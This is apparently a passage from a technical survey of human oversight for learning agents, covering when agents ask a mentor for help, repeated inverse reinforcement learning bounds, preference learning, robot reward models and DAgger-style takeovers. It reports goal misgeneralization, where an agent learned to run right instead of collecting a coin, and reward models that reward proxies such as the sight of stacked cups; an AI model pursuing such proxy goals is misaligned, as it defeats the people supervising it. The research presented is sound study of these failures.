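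In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of to get the coin. In the test levels, the coin was somewhere else, and the agent tended to run past or jump over it. This error is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues a goal that matched the real one only during training. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor.

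The agent asked for help whenever its confidence in its next action fell below a threshold. When the researchers set the threshold so that confidence fell below it on 20% of training steps, the agent also asked on about 20% of steps in the test levels, so moving the coin had hardly changed how often it was unsure. Help still improved the results, even when the agent asked very rarely, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

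Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the questions came early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin. A detector that compared the game's images with those from training did no better than asking at random.

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a program on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. The program easily beat every other method and even did better than the mentor playing alone, though such training would rarely be possible in practice. One version, which received the screen as input, asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the first agent's internal representation of the screen, and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's network had apparently not represented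 the coin at all, since training had never required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

This is a serious problem for any rule based on similarity. If distances come from a representation that leaves out the coin, a level with the coin in a new place looks familiar, and the agent won't ask for help. The theorem's assumption of local generalization then fails in the cases where the agent needs help.

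*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found similar difficulties across 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agents trained without access to the expert and then faced changed conditions in testing. Each step under the expert's control reduced the agent's score by an amount the researchers varied. They compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, and none was best in more than three environments. In several environments, asking at random, with only the frequency tuned, beat more sophisticated methods. In ten, a program trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better. The researchers concluded that confidence thresholds and novelty detectors are too simple to express good strategies.

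How often an agent asks for help can depend heavily on how much its environment has changed. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. When an agent was unsure, it consulted a language model instead of a person.

| Test maps | Share of steps on which the agent asked | Reached the goal without help | Reached the goal with the best helper |
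|---|---|---|---|
| New 8×8 maps, trained on 8×8 | 4–59% | 79% | 79% |
| 7×7 maps, trained on 8×8 | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| 4×4 maps, trained on 8×8 | 100% | 0% | 95% |

On maps of the familiar size, the best helpers almost never changed the agent's decision, so most questions were wasted. On smaller maps, the agent was unsure at every step and depended entirely on the helper's quality. With several mid-sized language models as helpers, it never reached the goal on 4×4 maps, although it asked just as often. The agent also didn't learn from the answers, so it would have kept asking at every step. To become self-sufficient, an agent has to store and reuse the answers, as the one in Plaut and colleagues' theorem does.

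### Asking only when help will help

The theorems assume a mentor who answers every question according to a fixed policy, but real people may be busy, slow or unsure how to help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a robot to predict how well it would manage alone and how much a person's help would achieve. It learned from 134 simulated exploration runs and asked mainly when it expected little progress alone and a large benefit from help.

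Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They could place waypoints to guide it and had to check the objects it detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule that detected when the robot was stuck or slow, and one with the learned alerts.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
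| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot asked for help about once a minute and explored more with fewer interruptions, but people didn't trust it significantly more or find its alerts more useful. The study also provides little evidence about catastrophes, because a robot that gets stuck can wait for help. *When to Ask for Help*, a 2022 paper on learning robots, deals with states from which the robot cannot recover on its own, for example after an arm pushes an object out of its own reach. According to Jiang and colleagues, the paper's method requests help in states that may be irreversible, but doesn't account for how good the help is likely to be.

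Knowing when to ask may transfer between tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents received a reward for each question they asked a person, depending on whether the question was useful. Separate agents trained on 120 tasks in either database queries or software engineering. On new tasks of the same kind, both asked more of the necessary questions and fewer unnecessary ones, and completed more of the tasks. Training in either domain also made agents better at asking in the other. These agents had to notice missing information, and a wrong answer did no lasting damage.

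## Correcting an agent over a series of tasks: repeated inverse reinforcement learning

In Plaut and colleagues' theorem, a mentor's answer helps only in similar states. An agent that knew what the mentor was trying to achieve could apply the answer much more widely. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a person's reward function from their behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many demonstrations this takes when an agent does a long series of different tasks for the same person. They proved an upper limit that does not grow with the number of tasks. But the person must also judge the agent's policy in every task, and the limit does not count those judgements.

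### Lasting preferences and known tasks

A reward for parking a car is easy to write down, but an agent that pursues only this reward may box in the neighbours. Amin and colleagues therefore split the reward into two parts:

reward in task t = θ + R_t

The first part, θ, represents the person's lasting preferences. It gives each state a number between −1 and 1, stays the same in every task, and is unknown to the agent. The second part, R_t, is the task's own reward, which the agent knows. The agent also knows how the environment responds to its actions, which can differ between tasks.

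In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy's value is more than a tolerance ε below the best policy's, the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done. Otherwise the person shows nothing. A policy's value is its discounted average reward per step, so an ε of 0.1 allows an average loss of 0.1 per step.

### Why one task is not enough

Watching a person walk around a carpet doesn't show how much they dislike stepping on it, and a reward that is equal in all states would fit any walk. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that observing the person in other environments can resolve some of this ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity is harmless because it is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

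Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible task. Amin and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when the two differ by the same constant in every state. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every state adds 0.2 to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, the task reward R = −θ′ distinguishes them, because adding it to θ′ gives every state zero reward and makes every policy optimal, while adding it to θ leaves some states better than others. The agent can therefore set the reward of one reference state to 0 and learn only the others.

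In the 2016 version, which had no task rewards, doubling all the rewards made no difference to behaviour either. Known task rewards remove this ambiguity by providing a unit for measuring the person's preferences. If a person gives up a task reward of 0.5 to keep off the carpet, they must dislike walking on it by at least 0.5.

### When the agent chooses the tasks

If the agent may design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It uses an environment with two actions in each state, staying there forever or moving permanently to the reference state. The reference state is worth 0, so the person stays in state s if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Their choice shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s), and the agent can set that threshold to any value by choosing R(s).

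Suppose θ(s) is −0.3. The agent knows at first only that it lies between −1 and 1.

| Demonstration | R(s) | θ(s) + R(s) | The person | What remains possible for θ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.05 | leaves | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.075 | stays | −0.375 to −0.25 |

Each demonstration halves the interval, so after eight its width is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. The agent can run this search in all states at once, with a separate threshold for each, because a demonstration shows what the person would do in every state. Reaching a given error therefore takes about log₂(2/error) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

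This makes the demonstrations sound easier than they are. With 1,000 states, eight demonstrations contain 8,000 decisions to stay or leave.

An agent can rarely design its own environment. Amin and Singh considered a learner that has to pick from a fixed list of environments, like a psychologist with a limited set of mazes for a mouse. They showed that repeatedly picking the most informative environment is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy. In the 2017 paper, the agent can also identify θ in one fixed environment by varying the task reward, but only if the available policies differ enough from one another, since the person's choices reveal nothing about θ when every action has the same effect.

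### When tasks arrive in any order

The second theorem allows the tasks to arrive in any order, even one designed to cause as many mistakes as possible. It limits the number of mistakes, because the agent may never identify θ in this setting. If the same task comes up every day, for example, the agent learns nothing more after the first demonstration, but it can copy that demonstration and make no more mistakes.

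The agent describes each policy by a list x of the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state. The policy's value is (θ + R)·x, the sum of each state's share times its reward. The agent keeps a set of candidates for θ that forms an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, and plans as if θ were the centre c. Here d is the number of states other than the reference state, or the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

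Suppose the agent's policy x turns out to be a mistake and the person demonstrates x*. The person's policy is better by more than ε under the true preferences, while the agent's looked at least as good under c:

(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The task reward cancels out, leaving a flat cut through the centre of the ellipsoid with θ on a known side. The agent discards the half that cannot contain θ and encloses the other half in the smallest possible ellipsoid. For example, a delivery robot whose ellipsoid is still centred at zero might go through a crowded lobby. The person then shows it an otherwise identical route through an empty corridor. This correction rules out every candidate θ that rates the lobby above the corridor, which is half of them.

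Each correction shrinks the volume to at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) of what it was. But no cut ever removes a candidate that is within ε/2 of θ in every dimension, so the volume cannot fall below a certain size, and the mistakes have to run out:

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

| Dimensions d | Minimum shrinkage per correction | Limit for ε = 0.1 | Limit for ε = 0.01 | Limit for ε = 0.001 |
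|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 270 | 410 | 550 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 1,100 | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 121,000 | 168,000 | 214,000 |

The limit on mistakes rises steeply with the number of features but only a little with a stricter tolerance. The small effect of a stricter tolerance is useful where catastrophes are possible, because averaging over time can hide them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single step into lava with a reward of −1 instead of 0 lowers the value by at most 0.01. A person with a tolerance of 0.1 would accept the policy. With a tolerance of 0.001, they would reject any such step in the first 200, and with five features the limit on mistakes would only double.

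Amin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm must make at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their construction, each task concerns a single state, and the task reward puts the threshold in the middle of the values still possible for that state. The agent is wrong about half the time, and each answer gives it information about only that state. This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about d, so a better algorithm might need far fewer demonstrations.

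### Showing one run instead of a whole policy

A person usually can't demonstrate a complete policy, but they can demonstrate a single run. In this version of the problem, the person checks each of the agent's actions as it happens and objects if it is worse than the best action by more than ε. They then take over from the state where the agent went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state and could be irrelevant.

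A single run also depends on chance, so the agent averages a batch of demonstrations before each cut. This raises the limit on mistakes to the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. A tolerance ten times stricter now requires about 100 times as many corrections. The agent also makes its mistakes in the actual environment, where some may be irreversible.

### The work of judging every policy

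A request to judge a policy is a query too. The total human time is

human time = number of tasks × time per judgement + number of mistakes × time per demonstration

The theorem limits the number of mistakes, and therefore of demonstrations, but not the number of judgements. Suppose a robot with five features does 10,000 tasks with a tolerance of 0.1, and that each judgement takes one minute and each demonstration takes ten. The demonstrations take at most 45 hours in total, but judging every task takes 167 hours, and that time grows with each additional task.

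Amin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the person only has to say whether the policy is good enough, not how good it is. They add that a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That may be reasonable for matters of taste, but harm that nobody foresees still matters. People also overlook clear dangers, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

They also note that the person can stop judging once the agent has identified θ. If no possible task could cause another mistake, the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ in every dimension. But a long run of good policies doesn't prove that the agent has identified θ, since the tasks may have been alike. An agent could skip the judgement whenever its policy would be acceptable under every candidate θ in its ellipsoid. But the theorem doesn't limit how many judgements would remain, because approval leaves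 the ellipsoid unchanged.

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, tested the ellipsoid method on a simulated highway where priorities varied. An ambulance, for example, should put speed first and may leave the road, while a bus should put safety first. The ellipsoid method needed more demonstrations than methods that adjust their estimate in small steps, although its theoretical guarantee was better. One reason is that it uses each demonstration for a single cut, while the other methods could reuse all earlier demonstrations. Belogolovsky and colleagues also objected that the ellipsoid method "demands constant expert monitoring" and left it out of their later experiments on medical treatment.

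### Learning from choices people make anyway

Monitoring takes no extra effort if the person would make the choice anyway. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, consider a navigation service that recommends a route and then observes which route the driver takes. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) shows that a series of decision processes with known dynamics fits the same framework. The agent sees the person's choice in every round, and researchers measure the regret of its recommendations instead of counting mistakes above a tolerance.

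Gollapudi and colleagues proved one regret bound that grows as d · log T over T rounds and another that doesn't depend on T but is exponential in d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give an efficient algorithm whose regret is at most 22d however long it runs, if the preferences and options are vectors of length at most 1. An AI system found the main result from a single prompt. The algorithm takes smaller steps in directions where it has already received many corrections. In one dimension, this makes the squared step sizes shrink roughly as 1/t², so their sum is finite. Without the adjustment they would shrink as 1/t, and the sum would grow with log T.

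Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reduced the order of the bound to √d, the lowest possible. The constant in the proof is about two million, so the bound is lower than 22d only above nine billion dimensions, and no efficient version of the algorithm is known. A bound on regret also allows infinitely many mistakes if they are small enough. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proved that the number of mistakes is finite if the options consist of whole-number quantities and a single option is always best.

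### When the demonstrator is not perfect

In the ellipsoid method, one bad demonstration can permanently exclude the true θ. Belogolovsky and colleagues allow for demonstrators whose preferences differ from the true ones, but only very slightly. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, each weight may be off by about 0.0004.

The work on regret tolerates much more. Let D be the total amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best ones. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, bound the regret by the order of

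d · log T + √(D · d · log T)

This compares the agent with what the person actually did. Comparing it with the best possible choices means adding the person's own shortfall. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) proves that this term is unavoidable in general. An agent that learns only from someone's choices cannot always tell their errors from their preferences. If a person's choices fall short by 10,000 in total, the agent may trail the person by only about 100, leaving out constants and the dimension, but in the worst case it will trail the best choices by 10,000.

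Other bounds allow for occasional wrong choices. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) prove that if the person makes C arbitrary errors, regret is at most of order (C + 1) · d · log d for a class of problems that includes choosing a fixed number of items from a list. The agent doesn't need to know C. It records which items the person must value more than others, and if the resulting ranking is circular, at least one choice was wrong.

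Cai and colleagues' theorem requires the person to choose an option at least as good as the agent's recommendation, not necessarily the best one. If the person sometimes chooses worse options than recommended, by a total of C, the limit becomes of order d + C. But the agent needs an upper bound on C in advance. Its updates can move its estimate only a limited total distance, so enough bad choices could leave the estimate too far from the true preferences to recover. The agent would then keep making poor recommendations even if every later choice were correct.

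### Recognising when the reward is known

A person could stop supervising if a test showed that the agent had seen enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. It assumes that the person sometimes takes worse actions, but chooses an action less often the worse it is. How often the person takes each action then shows how much better one action is than another, which perfectly optimal behaviour would not show.

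*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into a condition that a program can check by computing a matrix's rank. It extends the test to environments whose dynamics are only approximately known. It also gives conditions under which the demonstrations are enough to train an optimal agent in a particular new environment, even if they don't identify the whole reward.

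Belogolovsky and colleagues' medical experiments suggest that learning a reward can require less data to generalise to new cases than copying behaviour does. In a simulator built from the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they compared learning the reward with imitating treatment decisions directly. Imitation matched the decisions almost perfectly for patients in the training data, but did poorly on new patients until it had far more examples. The learned reward worked about equally well for both groups. However, the simulated doctors always acted optimally, and the reward-learning method had access to the simulator's true dynamics.

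## Reusing preferences from earlier tasks and environments

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the agent knows each task's reward and has to learn only the preferences that all the tasks share. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) studied an agent that doesn't know a new task's reward but has comparisons from earlier, similar tasks. If a robot has already learned to open windows and drawers, a person should have to answer fewer questions to teach it to open a door. The method needed a twentieth of the queries that PEBBLE used, but only after training on 1.5 million comparisons from ten earlier tasks.

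### Training a reward model to adapt quickly

Hejna and Sadigh reused old comparisons through model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which finds starting weights that a few training steps can turn into a good reward model for any one task. Training a single reward model on all the comparisons would be simpler, but different tasks can reward opposite movements, such as opening a window and closing it, and a model fitted to their average would fit neither task.

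Let ψ be the weights of the reward model, D_i the comparisons from earlier task i, and L the Bradley-Terry loss, which is high when the model predicts the answers badly. The inner step adapts the weights to one task:

ψ_i = ψ − α · gradient of L(ψ, D_i)

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way improves the predictions for task i. The outer step then improves the shared starting weights:

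new ψ = ψ − β · gradient of [sum over tasks of L(ψ_i, D_i)]

α and β set the step sizes. The outer step measures the loss after adaptation, so the starting weights can predict badly as long as a few comparisons are enough to correct them. Each training round used four tasks, with 32 comparisons per task to adapt the model and 32 to test it.

On a new task, the program repeats only the inner step, using the teacher's answers. In the robot-arm experiments, the teacher answered another 8 to 20 questions every 5,000 steps. Each time, the program reset the reward model to the pre-trained weights and adapted it again to all the answers so far. Without this reset, the agents did worse, though generally still better than agents trained with PEBBLE.

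### Results with a simulated teacher

The main tests used Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and a program that answered preference queries using the true reward. After pre-training on ten tasks, the agents learned six others. The table shows the query budgets. PEBBLE's budgets were set at 20 times the new method's to match the original PEBBLE experiments.

| New task | Hejna and Sadigh | PEBBLE | Queries saved |
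|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 200 | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Close a door | 200 | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Unlock a door | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Press a button | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 | 47,500 |
| Average | 817 | 16,333 | 15,517 |

With the smaller budgets, training with the pre-trained reward model matched training with the true reward on every task except pressing the button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of answers. On three tasks, Hejna and Sadigh could halve their budgets again with almost no loss in performance.

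Hejna and Sadigh also taught a simulated running robot to move at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds. This took about 100 queries, while PEBBLE was still far from succeeding after 1,000. But this comparison is less fair because they left out PEBBLE's initial free exploration, which helps with running tasks. They found that leaving out this step made little difference for robot arms.

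They trained policies in simulation, again with a simulated teacher, and tested them on a real arm. When reaching for a point, the arm stopped about 6 cm away on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

### Results with people

The main human test had a single participant, who already knew the method and the tasks. This person gave each policy 36 answers to teach a point to move to a goal, 48 for a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. They trained four policies at a time, two with each method, which took between 22 minutes and an hour per task. Each query took about 9 to 11 seconds, including waiting for the agents to train.

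With these answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window but made some progress on the door, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. The pre-trained reward model instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pre-training restricted the new reward too much.

Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, taught the two-jointed arm with 48 answers per policy. For all four users, the pre-trained model did better than PEBBLE. Its results declined when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

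Pairs of clips on which the reward models disagreed often looked identical to the user. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions, and chose half of the questions for the window and door tasks at random. On those two tasks, the user skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately with the pre-trained model. With that model, the robot soon began to handle the objects, which made the clips easier to tell apart.

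### When the pre-training pays for itself

The ten earlier tasks each came in 25 variations, such as different positions of the door, and each variation had 6,000 labelled comparisons:

10 × 25 × 6,000 = 1,500,000 labels

Dividing this by the average saving per new task gives the break-even point:

1,500,000 / 15,517 ≈ 97 new tasks

If all the new tasks were like sweeping the puck, pre-training would save as many queries as it used after about 32 tasks. If they were like closing a window, this would take about 395. Making the adaptation more efficient would hardly help, because even a method that needed no new answers would take about 92 average tasks to make up for the pre-training queries. Compared with a method that needs half as many queries as PEBBLE, it would take about 204 tasks.

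However, a program supplied all 1.5 million labels. It ran ready-made policies for the ten tasks, adding noise and some behaviour from other tasks, and compared the resulting clips using the known rewards. If such rewards and policies already exist, labelling requires only computing, so the method saves human time from the first new task. If people had to do the labelling at four seconds per label, pre-training would require about 1,670 hours of their time and save about 17 hours per new task.

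Hejna and Sadigh suggest a way to generate comparisons without a teacher for tasks where the agent has a good policy but nobody knows the reward. The program could generate them from the assumption that a policy trained to open drawers opens them better than a policy trained for something else. Someone would still have had to teach the original policies.

### Adding a preference without losing the task

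Sometimes a robot can already do a task, but a person wants it done differently. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found in *FLoRA* that training the existing reward model on a few new answers can damage it. They further trained the reward model of a simulated arm that could already close a drawer, using 200 comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. Afterwards, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations. The arm avoided the left side but might push the table instead of the drawer.

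To prevent this, they keep the original weights W fixed and add a small correction in each layer of the network:

output = W·x + B·A·x

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights in W, but in this set-up the matrices A and B together have only 8,192. Training changes only A and B, and B starts at zero, so the model begins with the original reward. The robots often needed fewer than 100 comparisons to adopt the new style, and they could still do the original task. But a program answered the queries, even in the tests on real robots. Marta and colleagues report that it made no difference when they answered the real-robot queries themselves.

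### Designing the environment along with the question

A reward learned in one environment can be wrong in another even if every answer was correct. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a route and the distance it covers on grass. The teacher's choice between routes A and B then depends on

reward(A) − reward(B) = w₁ · (difference in feature 1) + w₂ · (difference in feature 2) + …

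If both routes cover the same distance on grass, the difference in that feature is zero, so the answer provides no information about its weight. In a neighbourhood without grass, this is true of every pair of routes. The robot could answer every question about that neighbourhood correctly and still behave badly in a park.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, address this by changing the simulated environment between questions. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the weights and builds each question in two nested searches:

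- The inner search takes an environment as given. It draws several sets of weights from the distribution, keeps those that differ most, and plans the best route for each. It then finds the pair of routes with the highest expected information gain.
- The outer search looks for an environment in which that best pair is as informative as possible. A statistical model predicts which changes are worth trying, so the program needn't test them all.

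For example, one set of weights may treat grass as harmless and another as nearly as bad as asphalt. If the shortest route is paved, both lead to the same plan. Once the program covers part of that route with grass, the plans differ, and the person's choice shows which weights are closer to the truth.

Tung and colleagues simulated ten users in each of three domains and measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards across many combinations of features. CRED reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft in varying wind, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food through streets with different surfaces. It passed 0.95 within four queries in the spacecraft task and ten in the coffee task. A method that asked about its current best guess in a fixed environment levelled off at about 0.6, and its questions stopped being informative after roughly eight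 queries.

In a user study, 25 people answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The table shows the medians.

| | CRED | Random routes in random environments | Best guess in a fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
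| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All the differences in correlation between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant, except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. As in the 2017 Atari and robot experiments, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics.

CRED can vary only the features someone has listed. If the list omits gravel, no question will reveal how the person feels about it. The person also judges imagined scenes, so the simulator must be able to produce them. Searching through environments before every question takes a lot of computation.

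### General-purpose reward models for robots

Since 2025, several groups have trained reward models that use a video of a robot and a description of its task to estimate how well the robot is doing. They want to use one model for tasks it wasn't trained on, without asking people for comparisons.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to score whole attempts from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing a video with the wrong instruction or cutting it short. They tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts, with task descriptions that were not in their own training data. Their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. But its accuracy was uneven, with an error of 1.394 on one two-armed robot.

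They also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two new tasks, and measured success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person only had to label whether each attempt had succeeded. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so each task required at least 86 labels. The reward model replaced these labels, but the success rate was 10 to 25 percentage points lower.

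*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trained a model on a million recordings from 21 types of robot and on comparisons between recordings. A program generated the comparisons by assuming that a success is better than a failure, the right task is better than the wrong one, and a video is better than a version in which the robot undoes its progress. With this model, a real robot arm went from 20% to 85% success on one task in at most 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene between attempts.

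*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model without comparisons to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete, using the recordings' timestamps as labels. RynnValue and Robometer both had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts in 976 recordings from unfamiliar scenes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, RynnValue scored 0.704 and Robometer 0.655, which means they ordered about 85% and 83% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half right.

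Huang and colleagues tested online training on four new real-robot tasks. Training with RynnValue's reward led to 72.5% success, compared with 52.5% for Robometer and 48.8% for success labels alone. In all three cases, an operator labeled every attempt as a success or failure, and the researchers had already collected about 100 successful demonstrations per task.

### When transfer fails

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested Robometer on another set of new tasks. In one, a robot had to stack cups, some of which were already stacked at the start. Robometer estimated progress at about 50% before the robot had moved anything. Training on this reward reduced success from 45% to 5%, even though people also labelled whether each attempt had succeeded.

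They then trained Robometer further on five or ten extra recordings per task, mostly failures. Average success across three tasks rose from 40% to between 60% and 73%. Recordings of people acting out the mistakes with their own hands worked nearly as well as failures an operator staged with the robot, which take much longer to collect. After training on 20 of the robot's own attempts per task, the model ranked new attempts less accurately than it had without any extra training, though longer training, rather than the extra recordings, may have caused this.

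The method needed human work beyond the five or ten recordings. People still labelled success during training, and they scored 250 other attempts that the researchers used to choose how many recordings to include. Without such a test set, it would be hard to know when to stop adding data. Even so, the test scores were only loosely related to how well the robot later learned (a correlation of 0.40, not statistically significant). Lee and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation, perhaps because their reward models varied more in quality.

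Transfer is unreliable when the new task depends on a feature that the earlier tasks never varied, or that always varied together with something else. If every successful recording ends with stacked cups, a model can learn to reward the sight of stacked cups instead of the act of stacking them. To avoid relying on such coincidences, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the person's intent from preferred and rejected behaviour. When the robot encounters a new object, GIFT matches the situation to an earlier one that calls for the same behaviour, even if the two look different. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching by appearance or by the meaning of the objects' names.

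When Huang and colleagues trained models on different fractions of their data and tested them on new tasks, adding recordings of the same tasks soon stopped reducing the error, while adding new tasks kept reducing it. *RoboScape-R* (2025) reports that a narrower reward model gave meaningless rewards in a scene it hadn't been trained on, whereas a reward based on a broadly trained model of the environment still worked. Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward model from scratch to work better than adapting an old one when a new task is too different from the earlier ones.

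Some important features don't appear in the recordings. Cameras don't show how firmly a gripper holds a box, and when Huang and colleagues used their model to discard poor training data, success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to 0%. Liang and colleagues note that their model has not learned to recognise dangerous states. RynnValue's reward depends only on the time left, so a robot that carries coffee straight over a laptop can get a higher reward than one that goes around it. Someone who wants the longer route still has to teach the robot that preference.

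## Taking over from a robot while it learns

A person watching a robot in training can take the controls for a few seconds when it goes wrong. In Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiment, people stepped in only to prevent harm, but here they also help a robot that is stuck. Researchers have used takeovers to train real robot arms in an hour or two. But someone has to watch the whole time, and in several recent experiments that person controlled the arm for a third to a half of all steps. Newer systems therefore handle much of the rescuing automatically or try to learn more from each takeover.

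### Why copying drifts off course

The simplest way to learn from a person is to copy their demonstrations, by training a network to predict what they would do in each state. But demonstrations cover only the states the person reached. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further away. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this in a program that learned Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert player, which was also a program and planned its moves. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the copy never learned what to do right next to one and often got stuck there.

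Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and a step can cost at most 1. Over T steps, the guarantee is only

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T² · ε

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100, the same as failing at every step. In some problems, this cost does grow with the square of the number of steps, T.

Ross and colleagues' answer was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the expert's actions in the states the learner reaches. The expert first does the task, and the program trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy acts, while the expert gives the action they would have taken in every state it gets into. The program adds these answers to its data, retrains on everything and repeats the process. Leaving out a constant, the guarantee becomes

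cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u · T · ε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. In the example above, the extra cost falls from 100 to u. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying.

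In a racing game on a track floating in space, a person gave the correct steering for about 1,000 images per lap. After five laps of training, the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Simply copying the person's own driving didn't improve with more laps, because those laps were all much the same.

Fifteen laps required about 15,000 answers, one for every step. HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant, reduces this work by letting the person decide when to take over and training on their actions while they are in control.

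### Adding trial and error

A robot that only copies corrections cannot improve on them, so Luo, Xu and colleagues combined takeovers with reinforcement learning in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Most recent work on takeovers builds on their system, HIL-SERL.

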